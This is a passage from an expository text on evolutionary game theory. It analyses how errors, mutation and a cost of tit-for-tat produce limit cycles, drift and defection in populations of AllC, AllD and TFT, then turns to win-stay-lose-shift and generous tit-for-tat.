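The general theorem mentioned earlier rules out isolated cycles in any three-strategy replicator equation. One can understand this by following a small patch of neighbouring populations as they move through the triangle. If the game has an interior fixed point, one can weight the area of the triangle so that the weighted areas of all patches grow, all shrink, or all stay constant.

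Paths cannot cross a closed orbit, so the region inside it always maps onto itself and its weighted area cannot change. This is possible only if patches keep their weighted area everywhere. In that case there is also a conserved quantity, like V, and closed orbits fill a whole region, so a single closed orbit with spirals on either side cannot occur.

With errors alone, the game with AllC, AllD and TFT is of the area-preserving kind. A constant cost for TFT only changes the payoffs, so the theorem still applies, but patches now grow in area and no closed orbit remains. Every population that starts with all three strategies present ends in universal defection, except one that starts exactly at F or on the path leading to the fixed point on the AllD–TFT edge.

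Toupo and colleagues found the same outcome in the error-free, infinitely repeated game with Axelrod's tournament payoffs. If playing TFT has any positive cost, the population drifts from TFT to AllC, and AllD takes over.

Their payoffs give an interior fixed point when v is below 2/3, with a share v of AllD, (2 − v)/4 of TFT and the rest AllC. From their equations, the real part of its eigenvalues is v(2 + v)/8, which is again positive. A small cost therefore changes the error-free result from nearly certain cooperation to nearly certain defection.

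Mutation changes the argument about areas. Mutants flow into a strategy at a rate that does not depend on how common it already is, so the equation is no longer a replicator equation. Patches can now grow near F, where the cost dominates, and shrink near the edges, where a few mutants make a large proportional difference. The population then spirals outwards from the middle and inwards from the edges, so there must be a closed orbit in between. If this orbit attracts from both sides, it is called a stable limit cycle.

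### Adding both effects to the game with errors

Neither Baek and colleagues nor Toupo and colleagues combined errors, mutation and a cost of TFT, but for small μ and v the two contributions to the real part at F simply add up. The population spirals outwards if

v > μ · bθ[(b − c)² + 2c²] / (2c(bθ − c))

For b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this means a cost of more than about 1.5μ. With μ = 0.0001, a cost of 0.00015 per round is enough to undo the stabilising effect of mutation. This is less than a thousandth of what players earn per round at F.

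If the cost is only slightly higher, the population should settle on a small cycle around F. Larger values of v relative to μ give larger cycles. Averaging the effects of the cost and mutation over the 88-unit cycle suggests that they balance there when v is about ten times μ, or 0.001 in the example. This rough estimate indicates how a limit cycle could arise with execution errors. Smaller cycles expand because the effect of the cost is stronger, and larger ones contract because the effect of mutation is stronger. The population then returns to the same cycle after a small disturbance, which it never does on the neutral orbits.

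### The boundaries of the cycling region

Toupo and colleagues mapped where such cycles occur in the error-free game as the mutation rate and the cost of TFT vary, for seven patterns of mutation. In six of them, only one strategy mutates, and only into one other, for example TFT into AllC. In the seventh, every strategy mutates into each of the other two with probability μ, so a fraction 2μ of offspring mutate. Baek and colleagues use μ for this total fraction instead.

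Two boundaries enclose the cycling region in all seven cases. At the first, the real part of the eigenvalues at F changes sign, so F turns from a stable spiral into an unstable one and a small cycle appears around it. This is a Hopf bifurcation, called supercritical because the new cycle is stable.

As the cost rises further, the cycle expands until it touches the saddle point near the AllD–TFT edge. This second boundary is a homoclinic bifurcation, where the cycle becomes a path that takes infinitely long to leave the saddle and return to it. At higher costs, the cycle no longer exists, and populations that spiral outwards end in defection.

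For uniform mutation, Xu and Wang (2018), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, give values along one line through this map. With the same payoffs and μ = 0.006, they found:

| Cost of TFT | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | A stable mix, mostly AllC and TFT |
| 0.2 | A limit cycle |
| 0.24 | A limit cycle or a state near AllD, depending on the start |
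| 0.35 | A state near AllD |

The first two transitions follow from a short calculation. When v and μ are small, the sum of the eigenvalues at F is approximately v/2 − 3μ/v, which changes sign at v = √(6μ), or 0.19 for μ = 0.006. Near the AllD corner, the TFT share z changes at a rate of roughly 2z² − vz + μ, so a state of almost universal defection first appears at v = √(8μ), or 0.22. Both values fit Xu and Wang's results. When v is between these two values, the limit cycle is the only attractor, and even a population of defectors ends up cycling.

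Cycles require a much larger cost in the error-free game than in the game with errors. For μ = 0.0001, they begin at v = 0.024 without errors, compared with about 0.00015 when 1 per cent of moves fail. Payoffs are also larger in the error-free game, since two cooperators get 3 each, but that explains only a small part of the gap. AllD's share at F is only about v in this game. Defectors are so rare there that even a few mutants strongly damp the cycles, and the cost has to be fairly high to overcome this damping.

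Xu and Wang also added random noise, which can move the population from the cycle to the state near AllD and back. A higher cost of TFT raises the barrier to leaving the state near AllD. They note that a cycling population spends most of its time where AllC and TFT are common, so the cycle is fairly cooperative overall.

### How the pattern of mutation matters

Cycles arise no matter which strategy mutates into which other, but the details differ. If only TFT mutates, and only into AllC, no mutants appear in a population of defectors. The AllD corner therefore remains an attractor throughout, and the limit cycle can exist only alongside it. If only AllD mutates into AllC, the equilibrium at the corner shifts slightly to a state with a few AllC players and also remains an attractor.

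In that second case, Toupo and colleagues show a cycle for μ = 0.08 and a cost of 0.04. Defectors are nearly absent for most of the cycle and return in brief spikes. Although defectors exploit AllC players, mutation to AllC can protect cooperation here because each new AllC player replaces a defector.

Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, used matches of ten rounds, a TFT cost of 0.8 per match (0.08 per round) and uniform mutation. At mutation rates below 0.0016, the mixed fixed point is unstable and a state near AllD is an attractor. Between 0.0016 and 0.005, both are stable. Above 0.005, the attractor near AllD has merged with its saddle point and disappeared, so the mixed state is the only attractor.

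These changes occur in a different order from those Xu and Wang found when they raised the mutation rate at a fixed cost of 0.22. In their case, the state near AllD vanishes first, leaving the limit cycle as the only attractor until it shrinks to a stable mix at higher mutation rates. In Bladon and colleagues' example, the mixed state is already stable when the state near AllD vanishes.

Bladon and colleagues repeated their analysis with four rules for how players reproduce or imitate each other. The thresholds changed, but all four rules gave broadly similar results, including a region with limit cycles. This is evidence that the cycles do not depend on the exact form of the replicator equation. The evidence for the cycles is numerical, and Bladon and colleagues say they could not prove that the cycles exist or calculate where the region ends.

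The pattern of mutation may affect the amount of cooperation more than it affects whether cycles exist. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) found that less cooperation evolved in finite populations when they replaced uniform mutation with alternatives they considered reasonable.

### The conjecture about all patterns

In each of the seven cases that Toupo and colleagues analysed, the cycling region extends to the point where μ and v are both zero. They conjecture that this holds for every pattern of mutation, meaning every choice of which strategies mutate into which others and in what proportions, with μ setting the overall rate. If they are right, then for every such pattern the population has a stable limit cycle at some combinations of μ and v arbitrarily close to zero.

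They informally checked a few other patterns and said the conjecture "could well be false", although they suspected it was true. They thought the key step towards a proof would be to show that a curve of homoclinic bifurcations always starts from the point μ = v = 0.

The conjecture also does not mean that every small mutation rate produces cycles at every small cost. For uniform mutation at μ = 0.0001, a cost of 0.01 is too low for cycles, and the population settles into a stable mix. A cost that is too high leads to defection. Even where cycles exist, many starting points may lead to a state near AllD. Toupo and colleagues' remark that the slightest mutation lets a population avoid a collapse into defection is therefore too optimistic as a general statement.

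Toupo and Strogatz later studied the same question in rock-paper-scissors, hoping that it would be easier. A small amount η, by which a loss exceeds a win, takes the place of TFT's cost. Without mutation, any positive η makes the population spiral outwards towards the three corners. If mutation occurs at the same rate μ along n of the six possible routes, and equal shares remain a fixed point, that point becomes stable when μ exceeds η/(3n). Just below that rate, the population has a stable limit cycle. With all six routes open, the threshold is η/18.

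This proves the corresponding conjecture for patterns that preserve equal shares. Toupo and Strogatz found cycles arbitrarily close to the limit for each single route and for the pairs of routes they examined, but could not settle the general case. The proof does not carry over directly to AllC, AllD and TFT because it relies on a fixed point whose position is known exactly, whereas the repeated game without errors or a cost has a line of fixed points. The conjecture for the repeated game appears to remain open.

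## Finite populations and a fourth strategy

In an infinite population that starts above the dividing line, the frequencies of AllC, AllD and TFT cycle forever on a single orbit. Real populations are finite, so chance affects who reproduces and whom a player imitates, and a strategy that becomes rare enough disappears.

### How chance ends the cycles

Selection does not correct deviations from a closed orbit, so random ones accumulate. In a population of N players, one birth changes a share by 1/N. Steps in opposite directions mostly cancel, so moving a given distance takes a number of births proportional to N². If a generation consists of N births, this takes a number of generations proportional to N. Near F, random steps move the population outwards on average, because F is the peak of the conserved quantity |V| and every step away from it leads to a larger orbit.

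For b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, a rough calculation from the linear equations near F suggests that a population of 1,000 drifts from F to an orbit like the 88-unit cycle in about 150 generations. On that orbit, AllC and AllD each fall as low as about three players, so one of them is likely to die out soon.

If AllC dies out, TFT replaces AllD completely. When a new AllC player then appears, by mutation or experiment, AllC has a good chance of spreading until only about 2 per cent of players use TFT. If AllD dies out instead, the population reaches the same mix directly.

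This mix lies on the dividing line. In a population of 1,000 it has only about 20 TFT players. Chance can easily reduce that number, even to zero, and the next defectors to appear can then take over.

Drift therefore eventually carries the population into AllD's basin. Drift can also carry the population out again, because a few TFT players may by chance multiply past the threshold. The long-run outcome depends on how much time the population spends in each state.

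### A cost of TFT or errors

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak studied this question in 2005 for a game without errors in which TFT has a small cost. They found that a finite population with rare mutation moves from AllD to TFT to AllC and back, yet can spend most of its time at TFT. García and Traulsen noted in 2012 that this result requires a high enough continuation probability. The result is surprising because AllD is the only strategy in that game whose players, when everyone else uses it too, earn more than any single newcomer.

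It does not carry over to a game in which errors rather than a cost separate TFT from AllC. Sigmund calculated the long-run shares for 100 players in an endless game with vanishingly rare errors. Occasionally, a random player copies someone else, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, which is 0.9 plus a tenth of the payoff. New strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives, so nearly everyone uses the same strategy almost all the time.

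If only AllD and TFT are available, TFT prevails 97 per cent of the time at b = 2.5c and 99 per cent at b = 4c. If AllC is also available, AllD prevails 64 per cent of the time at b = 2.5c and 66 per cent at b = 4c. Although AllC does not last long, its presence lets defectors replace TFT.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, found a similar figure for 100 players who make errors in 1 per cent of moves. They included a fourth strategy, anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. AllD prevailed 61.9 per cent of the time and was also the most common strategy under much stronger selection. They proved that, in the limit of very weak selection, AllD is the most common strategy at any cost of cooperation.

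We can compare the effects of a cost and of errors directly in our running example. Let fᵢ be the newcomers' fitness and gᵢ the residents' fitness when there are i newcomers. The probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population, called its fixation probability, is

1 / [1 + the sum of (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂) … (gₖ/fₖ) over k = 1, …, N − 1]

A newcomer whose fitness always equals the residents' takes over with probability 1/N. For b = 1 and c = 0.5 in the endless game, with a fitness of 1 plus the payoff per round, the formula gives:

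| Game | Players | Time at AllD | Time at TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No errors, TFT costs 0.01** | 100 | 21% | 75% |
| **No errors, TFT costs 0.01** | 1,000 | 36% | 63% |
| **1% errors, no cost** | 100 | 73% | 17% |
| **1% errors, no cost** | 1,000 | 91% | 5% |

The main difference is that AllC replaces TFT more easily with errors than with the cost. With the cost, an AllC player among TFT players earns 0.50 and each TFT player earns 0.49. In a population of 100, about 73 AllC newcomers have to arrive, on average, before one takes over. With errors, the AllC player earns 0.4852 and each TFT player earns 0.2500, so the average falls to about seven newcomers.

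Leaving AllD is the slowest step in the game with errors. It takes about 29 TFT newcomers on average, while replacing AllC takes only about four defectors. Larger populations spend even more of their time in defection because the fixation probability of TFT among defectors falls roughly with the square root of N, while the probabilities of the other two steps hardly change.

The cost also has to be small for TFT to prevail. If it rises to 0.05 per round, a population of 100 spends 53 per cent of its time at AllD and 42 per cent at TFT.

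TFT still does better among defectors than a strategy with no advantage, which would take over from a single player with probability 1/N. Sigmund gives a rule for large populations under weak selection, where each of two strategies can resist the other when common. A single newcomer takes over with a probability above 1/N if the unstable mix contains less than one third of the newcomer's strategy. On the AllD–TFT edge, the TFT share of that mix is ẑ. With b = 1 and 1 per cent errors, a single TFT player among defectors therefore meets this condition if c is below 0.94. Without errors, the condition is w > 3c/(b + 2c), or w > 0.75 at b = 1 and c = 0.5.

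### Cycles that chance keeps going

If mutation is more frequent, all three strategies are usually present together. An infinite population may then spiral towards F, but random fluctuations prevent a finite one from settling there.

Bladon and colleagues demonstrated this for the error-free game with a cost for playing TFT. They chose a mutation rate at which the deterministic equations lead to a stable mix under all four of their rules for reproduction and imitation, but simulated populations of 10,000 players kept oscillating under every rule. The oscillations persist because chance repeatedly pushes the population away from F, and it spirals back each time. They have a characteristic frequency, which corresponds to a cycle of about 125 units of time in one example with 12,000 players.

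These oscillations shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the population size. Bladon and colleagues estimate that in populations of up to about 10,000 they can be as large as the strategies' average shares. The oscillations grow as the pull towards F weakens, so they are largest just before F becomes unstable and a limit cycle appears. Cycles in a finite population therefore do not prove that the deterministic equations have a limit cycle.

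Bladon and colleagues did not analyse errors with only these three strategies, but the same reasoning applies. With 1 per cent errors, c = 0.5 and a mutation rate of 0.0001, the pull towards F is extremely weak. Using the linear equations, we estimate that even in a population of 120,000, the TFT share would typically be about 10 percentage points from its value at F. In a population of a few thousand, such rare mutation hardly restrains drift.

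### Which mutations can occur

The calculations above assume that every absent strategy is equally likely to appear next. In 2012, García and Traulsen tested this assumption in a game without errors, using all eight deterministic strategies that specify a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. They compared the usual assumption, under which any strategy can mutate into any other, with an alternative in which a mutation changes just one of the three instructions.

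TFT differs from AllC in one instruction, the response to defection, and from AllD in two, the first move and the response to cooperation. If each mutation can change only one instruction, a population of defectors cannot produce a TFT player in a single mutation, but a TFT population can still produce AllC players. With unrestricted mutation, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and AllD overtook it only when selection was very strong. When mutations were limited to one instruction, AllD overtook TFT at a much lower selection strength.

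In the game with errors, if defectors try TFT half as often and nothing else changes, they wait twice as long for a successful TFT player. In our example with 100 players, the share of time spent at AllD rises from 73 to 84 per cent. Making all mutations rarer by the same factor would not change this percentage, because it depends on how often mutation introduces each strategy relative to the others.

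### Win-stay, lose-shift

TFT's difficulties come from its reaction to errors, which makes AllC profitable. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov, avoids them by also considering the player's own last move. A WSLS player repeats that move after earning b or b − c and switches after earning 0 or −c. The player therefore cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round.

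Suppose one of two cooperating WSLS players defects by mistake. That player earns b and defects again, while the other earns −c and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation. Cooperation therefore resumes after two rounds, whereas two TFT players keep retaliating until another error occurs.

WSLS also exploits AllC. Once a WSLS player defects by mistake against an AllC partner, it receives b and keeps defecting until the next error. AllC therefore cannot spread by neutral drift in a WSLS population, as it can among TFT players who make no errors.

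In the endless game with vanishingly rare errors, the payoffs per round are:

| Partner | What WSLS earns | What the partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | b − c/2 | b/2 − c |
| **AllD** | −c/2 | b/2 |
| **TFT** | (b − c)/2 | (b − c)/2 |
| **WSLS** | b − c | b − c |

AllD is the main threat to WSLS. A WSLS player who meets a defector earns 0 or −c in every round, so the player keeps switching and cooperates half the time. In a WSLS population, a defector therefore earns b/2 while the residents earn b − c. The residents can keep defectors out only if b − c > b/2, or b > 2c. With 1 per cent errors, the exact condition from You and colleagues is slightly stricter, requiring c/b to be below 0.49.

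If b > 2c, WSLS and AllD are bistable. Comparing their payoffs shows that WSLS spreads only if its share is above c/(b − c). This threshold is below one half when b > 3c, which gives WSLS the larger basin of attraction. Sigmund notes that if b > 2c, none of the other 15 deterministic strategies that react to the last round can invade WSLS.

Even at b = 4c, WSLS must make up a third of the population before it can spread among defectors. TFT can help because it needs only a small group to displace AllD. WSLS can then displace TFT, because it earns as much against TFT players as they earn against each other, and more against its own kind.

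In Sigmund's calculations for 100 players with AllC, AllD and WSLS available, WSLS prevails 90 per cent of the time at b = 4c, but AllD prevails 80 per cent of the time at b = 2.5c. Adding TFT raises the share of WSLS to 95 per cent at b = 4c and 50 per cent at b = 2.5c, even though TFT itself is not common.

With all 16 deterministic strategies and 1 per cent errors, Baek and colleagues found in 2016 that WSLS led at a low cost of cooperation, accounting for 26.0 per cent of the time compared with 10.9 per cent for AllD. At a higher cost, AllD led with 26.6 per cent and WSLS fell to 7.8 per cent. The cost-to-benefit ratio matters more once WSLS is available, because the leading strategy then changes as the cost approaches half the benefit, whereas AllD led at every cost among the reactive strategies.

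### Chaos with four strategies

With three strategies, two shares determine the third, so paths move in a plane and cannot be chaotic. Adding WSLS makes the dynamics three-dimensional. You et al. studied the replicator equation with AllC, AllD, TFT and WSLS in the endless game, with b = 1, an error rate of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.0001. For each value of c, they followed the population from about 20,000 starting mixes.

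At c = 0.2 there were two attractors, one near AllD and the other near WSLS. At c = 0.46 there was also a stable cycle of all four strategies. Averaged over time on this cycle, the TFT share is close to c and the AllD share is close to (1 − c)/2, as on the orbits without WSLS. The WSLS share is small.

As c falls from 0.475, the period of one of these cycles doubles repeatedly, until at c = 0.453 the mix of strategies never repeats. Paths that start close together then move apart, so small uncertainties about the present mix make long-term prediction impossible. However, the height of a peak in the WSLS share still helps to predict the next peak in the AllD share.

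The position of this transition depends weakly on the mutation rate μ. You et al. found that the values of c at which it begins and ends are roughly proportional to μ^0.1, so making mutation a thousand times rarer only about halves them. This is unusual, because a small mutation rate ordinarily shifts a fixed point by an amount proportional to the rate.

A calculation with the time averages helps to explain why such rare mutation matters. A rare WSLS player cooperates half the time with AllC, AllD and TFT partners alike. Its payoff is therefore

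b[(1 − ε)x + εy + z/2] − c/2

On every closed orbit of the three-strategy game, AllC and AllD have equal average shares, so the payoff of rare WSLS players averages (b − c)/2, the same as the population's average payoff. Over a full cycle, selection therefore neither spreads nor eliminates WSLS while it is rare, and even a small inflow of mutants can affect the outcome.

The chaos occurs only in a narrow range of c, and other starting points at nearby values of c lead to stable states. Still, it shows that the regular cycles of AllC, AllD and TFT need not persist when a fourth strategy is added. Bladon and colleagues added WSLS to a game with errors and also found large random oscillations in finite populations. WSLS was sometimes the most common strategy, even though the population fluctuated around a fixed point dominated by AllD.

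### Generous tit-for-tat

TFT players can also escape long feuds by sometimes forgiving a defection, which doesn't require them to remember their own moves. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) cooperates after a cooperation and, with probability q, after a defection. If intended cooperation fails with probability ε, two GTFT players cooperate at the long-run rate q/(q + ε). At ε = 0.01, this rate is 83 per cent for q = 0.05 and 97 per cent for q = 0.3, compared with 50 per cent for TFT.

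Generosity has a limit because it also benefits defectors. Ignoring errors, a defector in a GTFT population earns bq, while the residents earn b − c. GTFT can therefore resist AllD only if q is below 1 − c/b. When q equals 1 − c/b, every strategy earns the same against GTFT, and theorists often use the name only for this most generous version.

GTFT is also worse than TFT at spreading among defectors. It takes over from AllD only if its share exceeds

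cq / [(b − c)(1 − q)]

At c = 0.5 this threshold is 11 per cent for q = 0.1 and 43 per cent for q = 0.3. TFT with 1 per cent errors needs only about 2 per cent. Sigmund describes simulations with many randomly chosen reactive strategies, in which strategies close to AllD typically spread first, then one close to TFT, and finally one close to GTFT. Like WSLS, GTFT could not displace AllD alone, but it can spread once TFT has done so.

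In *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015) studied the replicator equation when AllD competes with a strategy very close to TFT and a generous strategy that always cooperates after a cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. They proved that in the donation game, if q is not too large, the generous strategy displaces the other two starting from a whole region of mixes. If q is larger, AllD can invade the generous strategy, and they conjecture that all three strategies can then persist together. The generous strategy takes the place of AllC in this model, and an AllC player who makes no errors is the case q = 1.

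Their model does not include AllC as a separate strategy, but AllC can still invade GTFT when players make errors. At c = 0.5, q = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, an AllC player earns about 0.004 more than the residents in a GTFT population, compared with 0.235 more in a TFT population. Generosity therefore greatly slows the shift from reciprocity through AllC to AllD but does not prevent it. Baek and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with randomly chosen probabilities. Generous strategies could maintain cooperation for long periods when c was low, but they eventually gave way to overly forgiving ones.

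Ochea (2012), in *Evolution of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Play under Logit Dynamics*, added GTFT and WSLS to the original three strategies. In his model, players are more likely to choose strategies that pay better, but they don't always do so. He found many combinations of three strategies that displace one another in a cycle, and irregular oscillations with four or five strategies. WSLS seemed to do well only when AllC was absent, which contrasts with the argument that WSLS benefits from exploiting AllC. A possible reason is that AllD gains more from exploiting AllC, earning b per round where WSLS earns b − c/2.

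### Does the choice of three strategies decide the result?

In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen object that AllC, AllD and TFT are a biased selection. Two of the three cooperate with their own kind, so a population would spend two thirds of its time in cooperation even if payoffs had no effect. The set also leaves out other strategies that, like TFT, respond to the partner's last move. García and Traulsen consider the model of Imhof and colleagues a good illustration of cycles but a problematic explanation of why cooperation evolves.

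They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity and letting evolution determine which ones matter. Strategies that are always rare can still affect the outcome if they provide a route from one common strategy to another. In their error-free simulations, including all eight reactive strategies reduced cooperation modestly but noticeably.

This objection is weaker for the endless game with errors. Two TFT players cooperate only half the time in that game, so the cooperation rates of pure AllC, AllD and TFT populations average exactly one half. The first move also has no effect on long-run payoffs, which reduces the eight strategies to four. The usual three leave out only anti-tit-for-tat, and Baek and colleagues report that removing it from the four would change the dynamics only slightly.

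Extending memory has a much larger effect. Adding WSLS makes it possible for a population to settle into lasting cooperation if b > 2c, which is impossible with only AllC, AllD and TFT at any positive error rate. Predictions about how much cooperation evolves, or whether it lasts, therefore depend on which strategies players can use.

García and Traulsen accept that the three-strategy model can be appropriate, but ask for a check against a less biased set of strategies. The best argument for using only three strategies is that one can identify the cause of each effect. The dividing line, the closed orbits and their averages all have exact formulas, and each step of the cycle has a simple explanation. With 16 strategies, a simulation can measure how often AllD prevails, but it is harder to work out why.

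Even a complete set of strategies of one complexity leaves out more complex ones, and adding those can change the results again. García and van Veelen argue that because every equilibrium of the unrestricted game can be invaded indirectly, how players explore new strategies may matter more for cooperation than how sophisticated those strategies are.

A 2026 paper by Russell and colleagues gives an example from a different repeated game, in which players follow a fixed sequence of moves and restart it whenever their moves differ. If the sequence has only two moves, with the second repeated forever, universal defection is the only equilibrium when T + P is at least 2R. In the donation game, this means b ≤ 2c, the same boundary as for WSLS. In both cases, a deviation is punished by one round of mutual defection, which is too mild when c/b is high. Longer sequences can start with more rounds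 of defection and so make cooperation stable at higher values of c/b. At c/b = 0.8, for example, at least five such rounds are needed.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) studied a much larger set of strategies, in which players could cooperate with any probability after each possible outcome of the last round, or of the last two rounds. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.0001, cooperation in the donation game mostly remained low. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, the population reached almost full cooperation. Under strong selection, it did so even at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95.

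Frequent mutation helps cooperation by supplying defecting populations with TFT-like strategies that can displace AllD. In large cooperative populations, it also maintains a variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards AllC. In small populations, however, more mutation shortens cooperative periods. When Nowak allowed only the 16 deterministic strategies that react to the last round, even large populations with frequent mutation did not reach full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

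Chance leaves a finite population mostly defecting when the strategies are AllC, AllD and TFT with errors and new strategies are rare, but these results show that this does not hold for every set of strategies or every mutation rate. Reciprocity nevertheless breaks down in the same way in Nowak's much richer model. Cooperative populations usually collapse after drift has made their members too lenient, and TFT-like strategies then start the recovery from defection.
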